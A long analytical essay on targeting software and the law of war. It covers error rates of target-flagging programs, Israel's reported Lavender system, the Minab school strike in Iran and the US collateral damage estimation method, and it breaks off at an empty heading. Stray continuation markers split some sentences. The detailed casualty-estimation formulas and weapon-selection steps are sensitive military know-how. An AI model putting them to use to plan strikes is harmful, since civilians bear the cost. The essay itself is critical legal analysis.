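If the territory had only 3,000 fighters, the same program would flag 2,700 of them and 9,970 civilians, and 21% of its flags would be correct. This is why an accuracy figure from one population is a poor guide to accuracy in another, and why scanning everybody is riskier than checking a short list of people whom analysts already suspect for independent reasons.

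The operators can raise the cut-off so that the program flags only people with higher scores. Suppose the program finds 60% of the fighters at this stricter setting and wrongly flags 0.1% of the civilians.

| | Looser cut-off | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 27,000 | 18,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 9,700 | 970 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 74% | 95% |
| Fighters missed | 3,000 | 12,000 |

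An army that moves from the stricter cut-off to the looser one correctly flags 9,000 more fighters but also wrongly flags 8,730 more civilians, so nearly half of the 17,730 people added to its list are civilians. Across the whole list, 74% of the flags are correct, but for people with scores between the two cut-offs the figure is only about half. An officer who knows only the overall figure could wrongly apply it to them. It is hard to see how attacking such a person without further evidence could respect the presumption of civilian status in Article 50(1).

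The term "false positive rate" is easily misunderstood. Engineers normally use it to mean the share of civilians that the program flags, which is 1% at the looser setting, but a commander may take it to mean the share of the list that is civilian, which is 26%. Even a specialist paper, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025), mixes the two up. It defines the term in the engineers' sense but later treats a list that is 99% correct as having a false positive rate of 1%.

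International humanitarian law sets no number for the cut-off. Wolf, a legal scholar, holds that the commander must estimate both kinds of error and weigh them, because a cut-off that spares more civilians also misses more fighters, which is a military disadvantage. In practice, whoever operates the software may end up making the choice. Moving the cut-off from strict to loose in the example has much the same effect as an order to treat nearly 9,000 more civilians as suspects, even though it looks like a technical adjustment and takes only a moment.

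### Where errors enter

Wolf's article divides the marking of a human target into stages so that an error can be traced to the stage where it occurred. The first stage is legal qualification, when somebody decides who may lawfully be a target, either one person at a time or a whole class, such as the active members of an armed group. The next is classification, which sorts each individual into or out of that class. Before classification can start, somebody has to choose a method (soldiers meeting people face to face, analysts reading files, or software with a person confirming its results) and the features to judge by. The last stage is identification and location, when the attackers establish that the person in a particular place is the one on their list.

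Armed forces have traditionally needed only classification or identification for any given target, not both. A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform can classify him without knowing his name. A team hunting a particular commander has to identify him, but already knows that he is a target. Software that lists people as targets from their records, before anyone knows where they are, makes both stages necessary, and their errors compound. If each stage is right nine times out of ten, and the errors are independent, only 81 attacks in 100 are aimed at a person who belongs on the list and is the one the attackers think he is.

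Wolf argues that the duty to verify under Article 57 applies at every stage. Otherwise an army could take great care in deciding which targets are lawful, then identify them carelessly without breaking the law. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war was a failure of identification, because the attackers mistook the embassy for a different building rather than deciding that an embassy was a lawful target.

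Much of the difficulty in classification comes from what Wolf calls proxy features. Software can sometimes look for the thing that makes a person a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, but more often it looks for a proxy, something that tends to go with it. A uniform is a very good proxy in a war between regular armies. Many armed groups wear none, so software has to combine many weak signs. In Wolf's invented figures, a person with all ten signs has a 90% chance of belonging to the group, someone with nine has 75% or 80%, and someone with eight has 70%. A contrary sign can count for far more than any of these. If the person is a woman, the chance might fall to 0.1%.

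Wolf's first recommendation is to measure the error rate, since without it nobody can tell whether another check is worthwhile. He considers a precaution feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Halving the errors does far more good when two in ten listed targets are civilians than when one in a hundred is, so an army must accept more delay in the first case. If the error rate is extremely high and nobody corrects it, using the method may amount to an indiscriminate attack, though Wolf doesn't say how high the rate must be. He doesn't assume that software must do worse than people, and he would want an army to compare the two before choosing.

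### Lavender, as Israeli officers described it

The most detailed public description of such a system comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister outlet Local Call. It relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. They described a program that analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers supplied data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the program searched the rest of the population for people with similar features. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant.

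Nobody outside the military knows the exact features Lavender uses. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine". Its example features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. War also forces civilians to change phones and addresses. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool using the same technology, relies on positive-unlabelled learning. Developers using this method have a set of people they believe to be militants and a much larger set whose status they don't know, but no confirmed civilians for comparison. Human Rights Watch considers the method inadequate for choosing targets, and objects that it starts from suspicion of a whole population whom the law presumes to be civilian.

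According to the officers, Lavender was at first an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that the program was 90% accurate in identifying an affiliation with Hamas. The army then gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists. Officers no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence or ask why the program had marked someone. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. If the 10% error rate held across that list, about 3,700 of them were wrongly identified as affiliated with Hamas.

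There is good reason to doubt that it did hold, because the cut-off moved. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that on days when they ran out of targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". At some settings the program began flagging police officers and civil defence workers. A sample of a few hundred cases would be enough to estimate the figure to within a few percentage points, but a sample drawn at one cut-off does not measure accuracy among the people whom a lower one adds. As the invented example shows, accuracy among them can be much lower than the average.

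"Affiliation with Hamas" is also a loose test, because Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force. A source who worked with the data science team said that the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. Whoever included them changed the class of people that the program searched for. Wolf thinks people alone probably handled the legal qualification of targets in Gaza, but this change means that may be true only in a formal sense. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, the true share of fighters was lower than 90%.

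B. said the remaining human check took him about 20 seconds for each suspected junior militant. He mainly made sure that the person was a man, often by listening to a voice. There are no women in the two military wings, so a marked woman was probably a mistake. In Wolf's terms, the person applies an extra feature after the program has finished. This can remove some errors, but it can't catch a civilian man marked by mistake. Another officer defended the practice by saying that a junior militant didn't justify the time. Yet a hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have given an hour to each of the 37,000 in a little over five weeks. Such a delay would be a military disadvantage, but a large army could probably bear it.

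B. also defended the machine. He said that everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is close to Arkin's argument about robots and anger, and it has some force where the alternative is a furious soldier choosing freely. But people still set the cut-off, decided what counted as Hamas and chose to accept the errors, and several of the officers described the mood at the time as vengeful.

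Once Lavender had marked someone, other programs tracked him. One of them, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, so that the air force could bomb it. Two of the officers put the casualty threshold for bombing a junior militant at 15 or 20 civilians. Another source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks was falling.

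These programs belong to Wolf's last stage, perhaps the most worrying part of the officers' account. The programs tracked phones. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", who was then bombed at home with his family. Checking for a male voice would not catch this error, since the person carrying the phone was also male. The 90% figure may not account for it either, because staff checked whether the people named in the sample belonged to Hamas, not who was carrying their phones. Human Rights Watch adds that neither phone-mast data nor a phone's GPS is accurate enough on its own to locate a person for a precision attack.

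### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In an April 2024 statement, published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. In a longer account (2024), last updated in October 2026, the IDF add that an entry in the database can never be the sole basis for marking a target. They say an analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike after an individual assessment of the expected harm.

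The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because the IDF mostly describe what their procedures require, while the officers describe what they say happened during a few weeks of intense bombing. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the IDF do not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

One part of the denial is hard to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of AI at the signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit first used in Gaza in 2021. He said that it rated people by their likeness to known militants, and that his staff ranked the results and chose the threshold. Whether or not that tool was Lavender, it did what the IDF says no Israeli system does. He also said that people make the final decisions, which fits the IDF's account.

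The evidence on the 20-second checks is weaker because it comes only from the unnamed officers, whose accounts are not fully consistent. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs, whereas others dated the sweeping approval of Lavender's lists to about the end of the second week and its widest use to some weeks later. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that works like "Where's Daddy?" but could not confirm its technical details or document when or where the military used any of these tools. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, concludes that the tools seem to have served speed more than accuracy, and that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the IDF's systems. The IDF say the tools reduce errors in intelligence analysis, but their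 account gives no error rate to compare with the officers' 10%.

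## Checking that a target is still a target: the Minab school strike

The errors that Israeli officers attributed to Lavender were made when the program first marked someone. A classification can also start out right and become wrong later, as appears to have happened in Minab, a city in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the city's Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and American records still listed it as part of the base.

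As of September 2026 the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, so most of the evidence about what American staff did comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. Their accounts agree on more than a reader would gather from the headlines.

### From naval building to school

Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. Just Security recounts that the school had a sports field painted on its asphalt, blue and pink walls, and a years-long online presence. Much of this was visible in satellite images. Those from 2013 show a single site, those from 2016 show the fence and a separate entrance, and those from December 2025 show people apparently playing in the yard. These dates come from 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that summarises CNN's findings.

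The school kept some ties to the base. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation published by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for families close to the Guard or other state institutions, and that some pupils were the children of officers who worked next door. Others were local children from the Baluch minority. These ties did not make the school a military objective, since children don't lose their protection because of a parent's job. Because the school was next to the base, any attack on the base could have harmed the children incidentally, and an attacker would have had to weigh that harm under the proportionality rule. But a UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school building itself was "the intended point of impact", according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed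 experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). If so, this was wrong-target harm rather than incidental harm.

The outdated entry, from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), still labelled the building as part of the naval installation. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that entry to draw up coordinates without checking it against recent images.

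One analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports this from a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which also found that staff had reviewed the building several times without updating the database. An American official gave the AP much the same account and said that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

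The *New York Times* reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, old images are only part of the explanation, because the fence and the separate entrance were already there in 2016. Anyone who compared an image from about 2019 with the target entry would have seen them.

The databases made it easy to lose such comparisons. The main one, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies. When reporters asked about these flaws, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly but spoke generally about the thoroughness of the agency's analysts.

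### The checks that remained

A school should be on the no-strike list, whatever the target database shows. Wes Bryant, who assessed civilian harm at the Pentagon until the administration cut back his office, told the AP that people there knew the list was out of date. The cuts stopped the office's work on updating it.

Optional vetting by the intelligence agencies could also have exposed the error. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping this vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it isn't clear whether it asked for formal vetting.

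Reviewers should have checked the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, which Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes as the usual practice for fixed targets chosen in advance. If something seems odd, reviewers can ask for software to compare satellite images in fine detail. Former officers told Albergotti that reviewers who had no older image for comparison would have had little reason to doubt the file. The officers didn't know whether anyone had requested the software comparison.

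Under US doctrine, military lawyers also take part throughout the process. But a lawyer who reads in the target's file that a building belongs to an enemy navy will probably conclude, correctly, that such a building is a lawful target. Just Security therefore doubts that legal review could have caught this error, which was in the file itself.

Several reviews may add little if most of the reviewers rely on the same entry. Suppose, using invented figures, that four people review a misclassified building and that each would miss the error one time in five when working from fresh evidence. If all four work independently from fresh evidence, they all miss it 16 times in 10,000. If three of them read only the existing entry, they cannot catch the error, so it gets through whenever the fourth reviewer misses it, which is 2,000 times in 10,000, although the file would list four reviews in both cases.

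In a July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen writes that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", to supply targets in time for the start of the war. Xinhua's summary adds that both databases, MIDB and MARS, clearly showed that staff had to update the information before using it. Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets, so analysts first updated those they considered most urgent, mainly missile launchers and aircraft that could move and threaten American forces. When the war began, they had not reached many of the lower-priority sites, including the one in Minab.

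If CNN's sources are right, the computers displayed a correct warning and the people with authority to act on it disregarded it, which is almost the reverse of automation bias.

The Maven Smart System's role is harder to establish. This targeting platform from Palantir grew out of the Project Maven video software. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, where staff can plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. It can suggest targets and weapons, and it includes language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, that summarise documents. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. It has not been made public whether the school was among them.

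### The morning of the strike

News of bombs falling on Tehran reached the school at around 9:40 a.m., and the staff began calling parents to come and collect their children. State media announced the closure of all schools at 10:15. One father took his ten-year-old son home and offered two young relatives a lift, but they said their father was on his way. About ten minutes later he heard the explosions.

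Just Security puts the strike between about 10:00 and 10:45. The UN mission puts it between 10:30 and 11:30, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).

The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires from its ships, and no other country in the war is known to have them. President Trump at first blamed Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that on 19 May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged that the Pentagon's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

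Accounts differ on how many missiles hit the school. Just Security describes three. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second hit directly, and the third probably landed nearby. The UN mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, but only two hits on the school, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. Bloomberg reported in September that a total of two missiles hit the school and its grounds. The AP found damage to at least five buildings in the compound but could not establish how many munitions hit the school. The accounts probably differ partly because they cover different areas. Two direct hits and a third missile close by would fit most of the evidence.

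The best-documented death toll is 157, including 123 children. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, spent months identifying the dead by name and gives a possible range of 157 to 168. The UN mission counted at least 156 dead at the school, and Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) gives the mission's total as more than 150, about 120 of them children. Minab's prosecutor also gave 156, although the groups he listed add up to 155. Iranian state media settled on 168. Cohen attributes to them a figure of 168 children and 14 adults, but 168 is probably the total number of dead, not the number of children.

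### People, ignored warnings or software

Three investigations by news organisations gave explanations that sound incompatible.

In March, Albergotti's sources told the news site Semafor that people were to blame, not AI. They said analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. In July, CNN shifted the emphasis from the analysts to the commanders who had bypassed the warnings. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation, but its headline goes further than the findings it lists, in which AI is one of several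 causes.

| Report | Main failure | Part played by software |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor, March (Albergotti) | Analysts missed the change or did not record it | None in the error; it might have caught it |
| *Los Angeles Times* (The Decoder) | The 2019 note never reached the target database | Unconnected systems |
| CNN, July (Cohen) | Commanders bypassed warnings | The databases displayed the warnings |
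| Bloomberg, September (Erfan) | Old data and images, and fewer staff | People relied on AI too much |

Most of these explanations are compatible. Analysts could have failed to correct the entry for years, the one correction could have stayed in the wrong system, and commanders under pressure could then have used the entry despite the warning. Overreliance on AI also fits this sequence if it means that people trusted the software too much, rather than that a program mistook a school for a naval building. Staff may have trusted a target file because Maven had assembled it, or managers may have assumed that fast software could replace the hours an analyst used to spend on each site. Semafor's sources denied only that AI had caused the original mistake. Just Security raises the further possibility that Maven or a similar tool copied the old DIA label into the strike plan and made it look like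 fresh analysis.

One part of the March account is hard to reconcile with the later ones. Reviewers who saw a notice that the file needed updating would have had good reason to doubt it. The warnings may have reached only the senior commanders, or may have been lost when another program copied the record. Albergotti's sources may also have been describing how reviews normally work, since several were former officers. CNN's account deserves more weight on this point because it concerns these particular targets, though it too depends on a few unnamed people.

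Semafor's sources also claimed that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Software is well suited to comparing images from different years, and targeting specialists told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automatic check against services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. But Semafor's sources were comparing people who were working in a hurry with software that nobody is known to have used on this building. A program that can detect a new fence helps only if someone supplies both images and acts on the result.

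The DIA oversees both MIDB and MARS, so the government was responsible for correcting the outdated record, whichever company's program displayed it. Palantir would bear more responsibility if Maven had removed the warning or hidden the age of the data, but the published accounts don't establish that it did either.

### What the inquiry leaves open

The Pentagon seems to have known early that the United States was responsible. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports that, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, the United States knew this within hours. Press TV is Iranian state media, but an American official also told the AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school site. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment.

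In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They suspected that leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment, because a similar DIA assessment the year before had contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Another official said the independent investigation replaced the third stage. One of Cohen's sources replied that both could have been done at the same time.

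The investigating general submitted a report to Central Command in April. Central Command kept it for further examination and allowed only a few officers to see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators. This secrecy is a practical problem as well as a political one, because American forces were still attacking Iran and officers choosing targets from the same databases could have used the lessons. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, by contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

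The public record therefore lacks several facts that matter for judging the strike: who decided to bypass the warnings, whether anybody vetted this target, whether a reviewer looked at a recent image in the last two days, and whether anyone reassessed the site between the first missile and the ones that followed.

Even the reason for choosing the building is in dispute. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports the UN mission's finding that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. CNN instead described a low-priority target that nobody had time to update. Both accounts could be true if a report about a commander somewhere on the base led planners to strike every building listed as part of it. But if the report placed him in that particular building, somebody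 must have been thinking about the building shortly before the attack, which makes it much harder to explain how nobody noticed it was a working school.

### Was a proper check feasible?

Article 57 required the attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and by most measures the school was easy to check. It was a fixed building that satellites could photograph freely, and recent images, maps and the school's own web pages were available from open sources. The United States and Israel also chose the day the war began. Just Security doubts that a strike based on data so many years out of date could meet the standard.

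The best defence is that feasibility has to be judged across the whole workload. Central Command was preparing a very large number of targets with limited staff. An analyst who spent an hour on a fixed naval building had an hour less for a mobile launcher that might kill American sailors that afternoon. Starting with the launchers was sensible, and the law allows commanders to take such military considerations into account.

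But the order in which staff check targets doesn't determine whether they may attack the ones they haven't checked. The commanders could have left out fixed sites with outdated entries until somebody had looked at them, and the military itself had not ranked the Minab site as urgent. Waiting might have lost some advantage, since the first strikes of a war benefit from surprise and the people on a base can leave. That could justify a somewhat less thorough check, but it hardly justifies not comparing one recent image with an old label, which would probably have taken minutes.

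The UN mission's version would change this argument somewhat, because a senior commander might have left within the hour and waiting could have meant losing the target. But the attackers would still have needed reasonable grounds to believe he was there, and any recent image they examined for that purpose would probably have shown the playground.

Staff shortages are a less convincing excuse for the state than for an individual officer, who can do only what the available people and equipment allow. The government sets staffing levels, and it had known for years that its target data was out of date. The duty to take constant care applies to the armed forces as a whole, and a state that reduces its own capacity to check can't easily cite the resulting shortage as proof that checking was infeasible.

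The public evidence supports a strong case that the United States broke the duty to verify, regardless of what Maven did. The case also doesn't depend on resolving the dispute over honest mistakes. Even the more lenient American reading of distinction requires the attacker's belief to be reasonable, which is hard to say of a belief based on an entry marked as needing an update.

### War crime or dereliction of duty

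The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, the United States had been reckless, not just negligent, because it had attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike in Lamerd on the same day.

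"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court requires for a conviction. The mission also had to work without American help because the US government did not answer its requests for information and meetings. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

Two parts of the finding need a fuller argument than the conclusion gives. One is the word "indiscriminate", which usually brings to mind unguided rockets fired at a town. Here a precise missile hit the building the attacker had aimed at. Article 51(4)(a) of the Protocol includes attacks "not directed at a specific military objective" in its definition of indiscriminate attacks, so one could argue that an attacker who doesn't check what a building is has not directed the attack at a military objective. But unless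 the recklessness is clear, that reading blurs the line between an indiscriminate attack and a mistaken one.

The other is evidence of what the attackers knew. Satellite images can prove that the building was visibly a school, but not that anyone who approved the strike had seen the images. CNN's report of bypassed warnings is probably the best public evidence on this point, but it relies on unnamed officials whom a court would want to question.

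Just Security finds a breach of international humanitarian law but doubts that the strike was a war crime. It focuses on a different offence, intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects, under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. That offence requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the chain appears to have known that the building was a working school. Its conclusion therefore conflicts less with the mission's than it seems to, because the mission relied on recklessness and on the broader view of war crimes that Hathaway and Khan found many scholars share.

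The analysis also considers whether commanders could be criminally responsible for their subordinates' acts. Under the same treaty, a commander must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. Just Security thought this test was unlikely to be met unless somebody had specifically warned commanders that the building was misclassified, but it published the analysis before CNN reported the warnings in the databases. Those warnings strengthen the case against the commanders, but they concerned the age of the information and, as far as anyone has reported, did not identify any building as a school.

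How much this difference matters depends on what counts as a substantial risk. In an invented example, a commander approves 500 fixed targets with outdated entries, and one in every hundred such buildings has become civilian. The risk that any one target is civilian is only 1%, which a defence lawyer would call slight. But the commander should expect to hit about five civilian buildings, and if the errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one is over 99%. A court may see carelessness if it considers each strike separately, but recklessness if it considers the decision to ignore the warnings for the whole list. The second approach seems to fit the facts better, since the commanders reportedly made one decision about the warnings, not one for each building. Nobody has published the real proportion of outdated entries that were wrong, or shown what the commanders thought it was.

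Just Security considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the American military code, a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to carry it out. They would not have to prove that the person intended to hit a school. But the offence applies only to people in uniform, not to civilian analysts, contractors or the Pentagon's political leaders. Prosecutors would also still have to tie the failure to a particular person.

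### Why the fault has no obvious owner

The division of work makes that last condition hard to meet. The table shows who seems to have known what, assuming the published accounts are accurate and the lawyers followed normal doctrine.

| Who | What they apparently knew | Their part in the strike |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst in 2019 | The building had become a school | None |
| Staff who maintained the database | Many entries were old | They left this one unchanged |
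| Targeting officers | The file listed a naval building | They produced the coordinates |
| Military lawyers | The file listed a naval building | They reviewed the target's legality |
| Senior commanders | Much of the target data was badly out of date | They approved the strikes |

The analyst who knew most had no say in the strike, and the people who approved it did not know about the school. Criminal law generally requires the guilty act and the guilty state of mind to belong to the same person, or to people who share a plan. Prosecutors therefore can't combine the analyst's knowledge with a commander's decision to convict either of them.

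Each person could also offer a defence that sounds reasonable by itself. The analyst recorded the change, and the database staff may never have seen the note. The officers used the official source, and the lawyers applied the law correctly to the facts they had. The commanders could say that they expected intelligence staff to remove schools from the list. Each of them relied on somebody else's check, and software makes this easier, because a record that has passed through several systems looks the same whether or not anyone has examined it. An American official told Cohen that the inquiry was taking so long because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That history would also help any individual defendant.

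States can't use this defence. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, a state is responsible for all the acts of its armed forces, and it can breach the duty to verify even if no single official knew everything. It is enough that the United States had the means to find out that the building was a school, did find out in 2019, and attacked it anyway. The remedies against a state are compensation and an investigation, and the UN mission called for both. A finding against the state would not personally penalise the officers who set the warnings aside.

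Those officers are the most likely exception to the pattern. They reportedly knew that the data was unreliable, had the authority to order an update or remove the targets, and chose to do neither. If CNN's account is accurate, the fault shared among people further down the chain does little to excuse them. The report that Central Command has held since April may include their names, the content of the warnings they received, and who was pressing them for targets.

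## Estimating civilian harm and choosing the weapon

Once staff accept a target as lawful, they estimate how many civilians the strike would harm and look for a weapon that would harm fewer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) describes American forces' standard method step by step. The current edition is classified, according to Defense Daily, and the 2009 text omits the weapons data and population figures, so the worked example below uses invented data.

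Users of the method have to answer five questions. Is the target what they think it is? Are there civilians or protected buildings within the weapon's reach? Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, spare them and still achieve the attack's aim? If not, how many people will the attack probably hurt? Is that harm excessive, or does somebody more senior need to decide? In a note next to the first question, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that most recent incidents resulted from misidentified targets, which fits what CNA found in Afghanistan. Their later edition, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), rewords that question to show that identification is not mainly the estimator's job. The estimator therefore calculates harm around a target that somebody else has identified.

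### The no-strike list and the hazard radius

Staff compile the no-strike list by searching MIDB, the main target database, for the codes that mark protected types of building. The Defense Intelligence Agency verifies the entries. Each command then checks for typical errors, such as coordinates for the centre of a city instead of the building. It must update the list at least once a year, and may also add an unverified building to protect it until it can be verified.

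If a protected building stands inside a military base, the base goes on the target list and the building on the no-strike list. The two may share an identification number, so staff have to tell them apart by the category code, a suffix and usually the name. A program that dropped the category code could treat a clinic as a barracks.

Under the 2009 rules, images used for an estimate may be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if nothing suggests that the area has changed. Following this rule would probably have revealed the school at Minab, where the images were reportedly seven years old.

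Each weapon has a hazard radius, which combines how far the warhead's effects reach with how far from the target it may land. A bomb can miss its coordinates, and the coordinates can be slightly wrong. For each error, the staff use the distance that covers 90% of cases:

R = r + √(d² + t²)

*R* is the hazard radius, *r* the reach of the warhead's effects, *d* the delivery error and *t* the error in the target's location. The square root is the manual's rule for combining the two errors. The manual describes the tables only as combining the reach with the errors, and the natural reading is that the reach is added. If *d* is 8 metres, *t* is 6 metres and *r* is 20 metres, the total error is 10 metres and the hazard radius is 30 metres.

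### One building, level by level

In the earlier example of the suspected rocket store, the staff plan to aim at the middle of the store. The block of flats is 12 metres from the store and 20 metres from the aim point, and an open-air market is 60 metres from the aim point. At each level, the staff draw the hazard radius on a recent image and look for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the result is "low" and they may attack within that level's restrictions. Otherwise, the result is "high" and they go on to the next level.

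| Level | What the staff assume | Invented radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon | 500 m from the edge of the site | High: flats and market |
| 2 | Any guided weapon with a single warhead | 250 m from the aimpoint | High: flats and market |
| 3 | One 500-pound guided bomb that buries itself before exploding | 45 m | High: flats only |
| 4 | The same bomb exploding inside the store, near concrete flats | 30 m | High: flats only |
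| 5 | The same bomb, with a count of the people affected | 30 m | A casualty estimate |

Level 1 also covers questions that staff can't answer by drawing a circle on a map. If the store also served civilians, or if hitting it might release poisonous gas or cause a flood, staff would have to estimate casualties whatever the later levels showed. Unguided weapons can't pass at level 2. In the 2009 edition, staff compare the size of the target with the distance by which the weapon is likely to miss, then go on to level 3 regardless of the result.

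The fuse makes the biggest difference at level 3. A bomb that explodes on the surface throws fragments perhaps 150 metres in this example, far enough to reach the market. If it explodes underground, the main danger is earth and rubble from the crater, and the radius shrinks to 45 metres. At level 4 the staff also consider what nearby buildings are made of and the direction of the attack. Bombs tend to land beyond the aimpoint and throw most of their fragments forward, so the aircraft should attack on a line that carries the bomb away from the flats. The 2009 edition required a restriction on direction at this level, but the 2015 edition only recommends one unless the weapon plan needs it.

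A smaller bomb with a radius of 18 metres would pass level 4, and nobody would have to estimate casualties. Suppose, though, that it can't get through the store's concrete roof. The staff can still move the aimpoint to the far end of the store, 26 metres from the flats, but that is inside the 30-metre radius too. They therefore go to level 5 and use this formula:

E = (A / 1,000) × p × D × c

*E* is the casualty estimate, *A* is the building's floor area in square feet, *p* is the share of that area inside the hazard radius, and *D* is the number of people per 1,000 square feet at that time of day. The casualty factor, *c*, is 1 for people outdoors. For people indoors, it is 1 if any part of their building lies within half the hazard radius, and 0.25 if the building lies only in the outer half.

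The block has four floors and 16,000 square feet. The population table gives 2 people per 1,000 square feet at midday and 6 at night. If the staff aim at the middle of the store, 80% of the block is inside the radius, all of it in the outer half. The night estimate is therefore 16 × 0.8 × 6 × 0.25 = 19.2, which they round up to 20. Aiming at the far end reduces the share inside the radius to 35%.

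| Aimpoint | Estimate at midday | Estimate at night |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the store | 7 | 20 |
| Far end of the store | 3 | 9 |

The staff cut the estimate from 20 to 3 by changing the hour of the strike and moving the aimpoint six metres, without changing the bomb. They then compare the estimate with the casualty threshold. An estimate at or below the threshold is labelled "low", even if it represents many people.

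Small changes can also have large effects because the method uses abrupt cutoffs. With the middle aimpoint, a bomb with a radius of 38 metres gives a night estimate of 24. A bomb with a radius of 42 metres gives 96, which is everybody in the block, because the nearest wall now falls within half the radius and the casualty factor jumps from 0.25 to 1. The effects of a real blast don't change that abruptly over four metres. This is one good reason not to present the result as an expected "casualty count", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff insist nobody should do.

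### What the method leaves out

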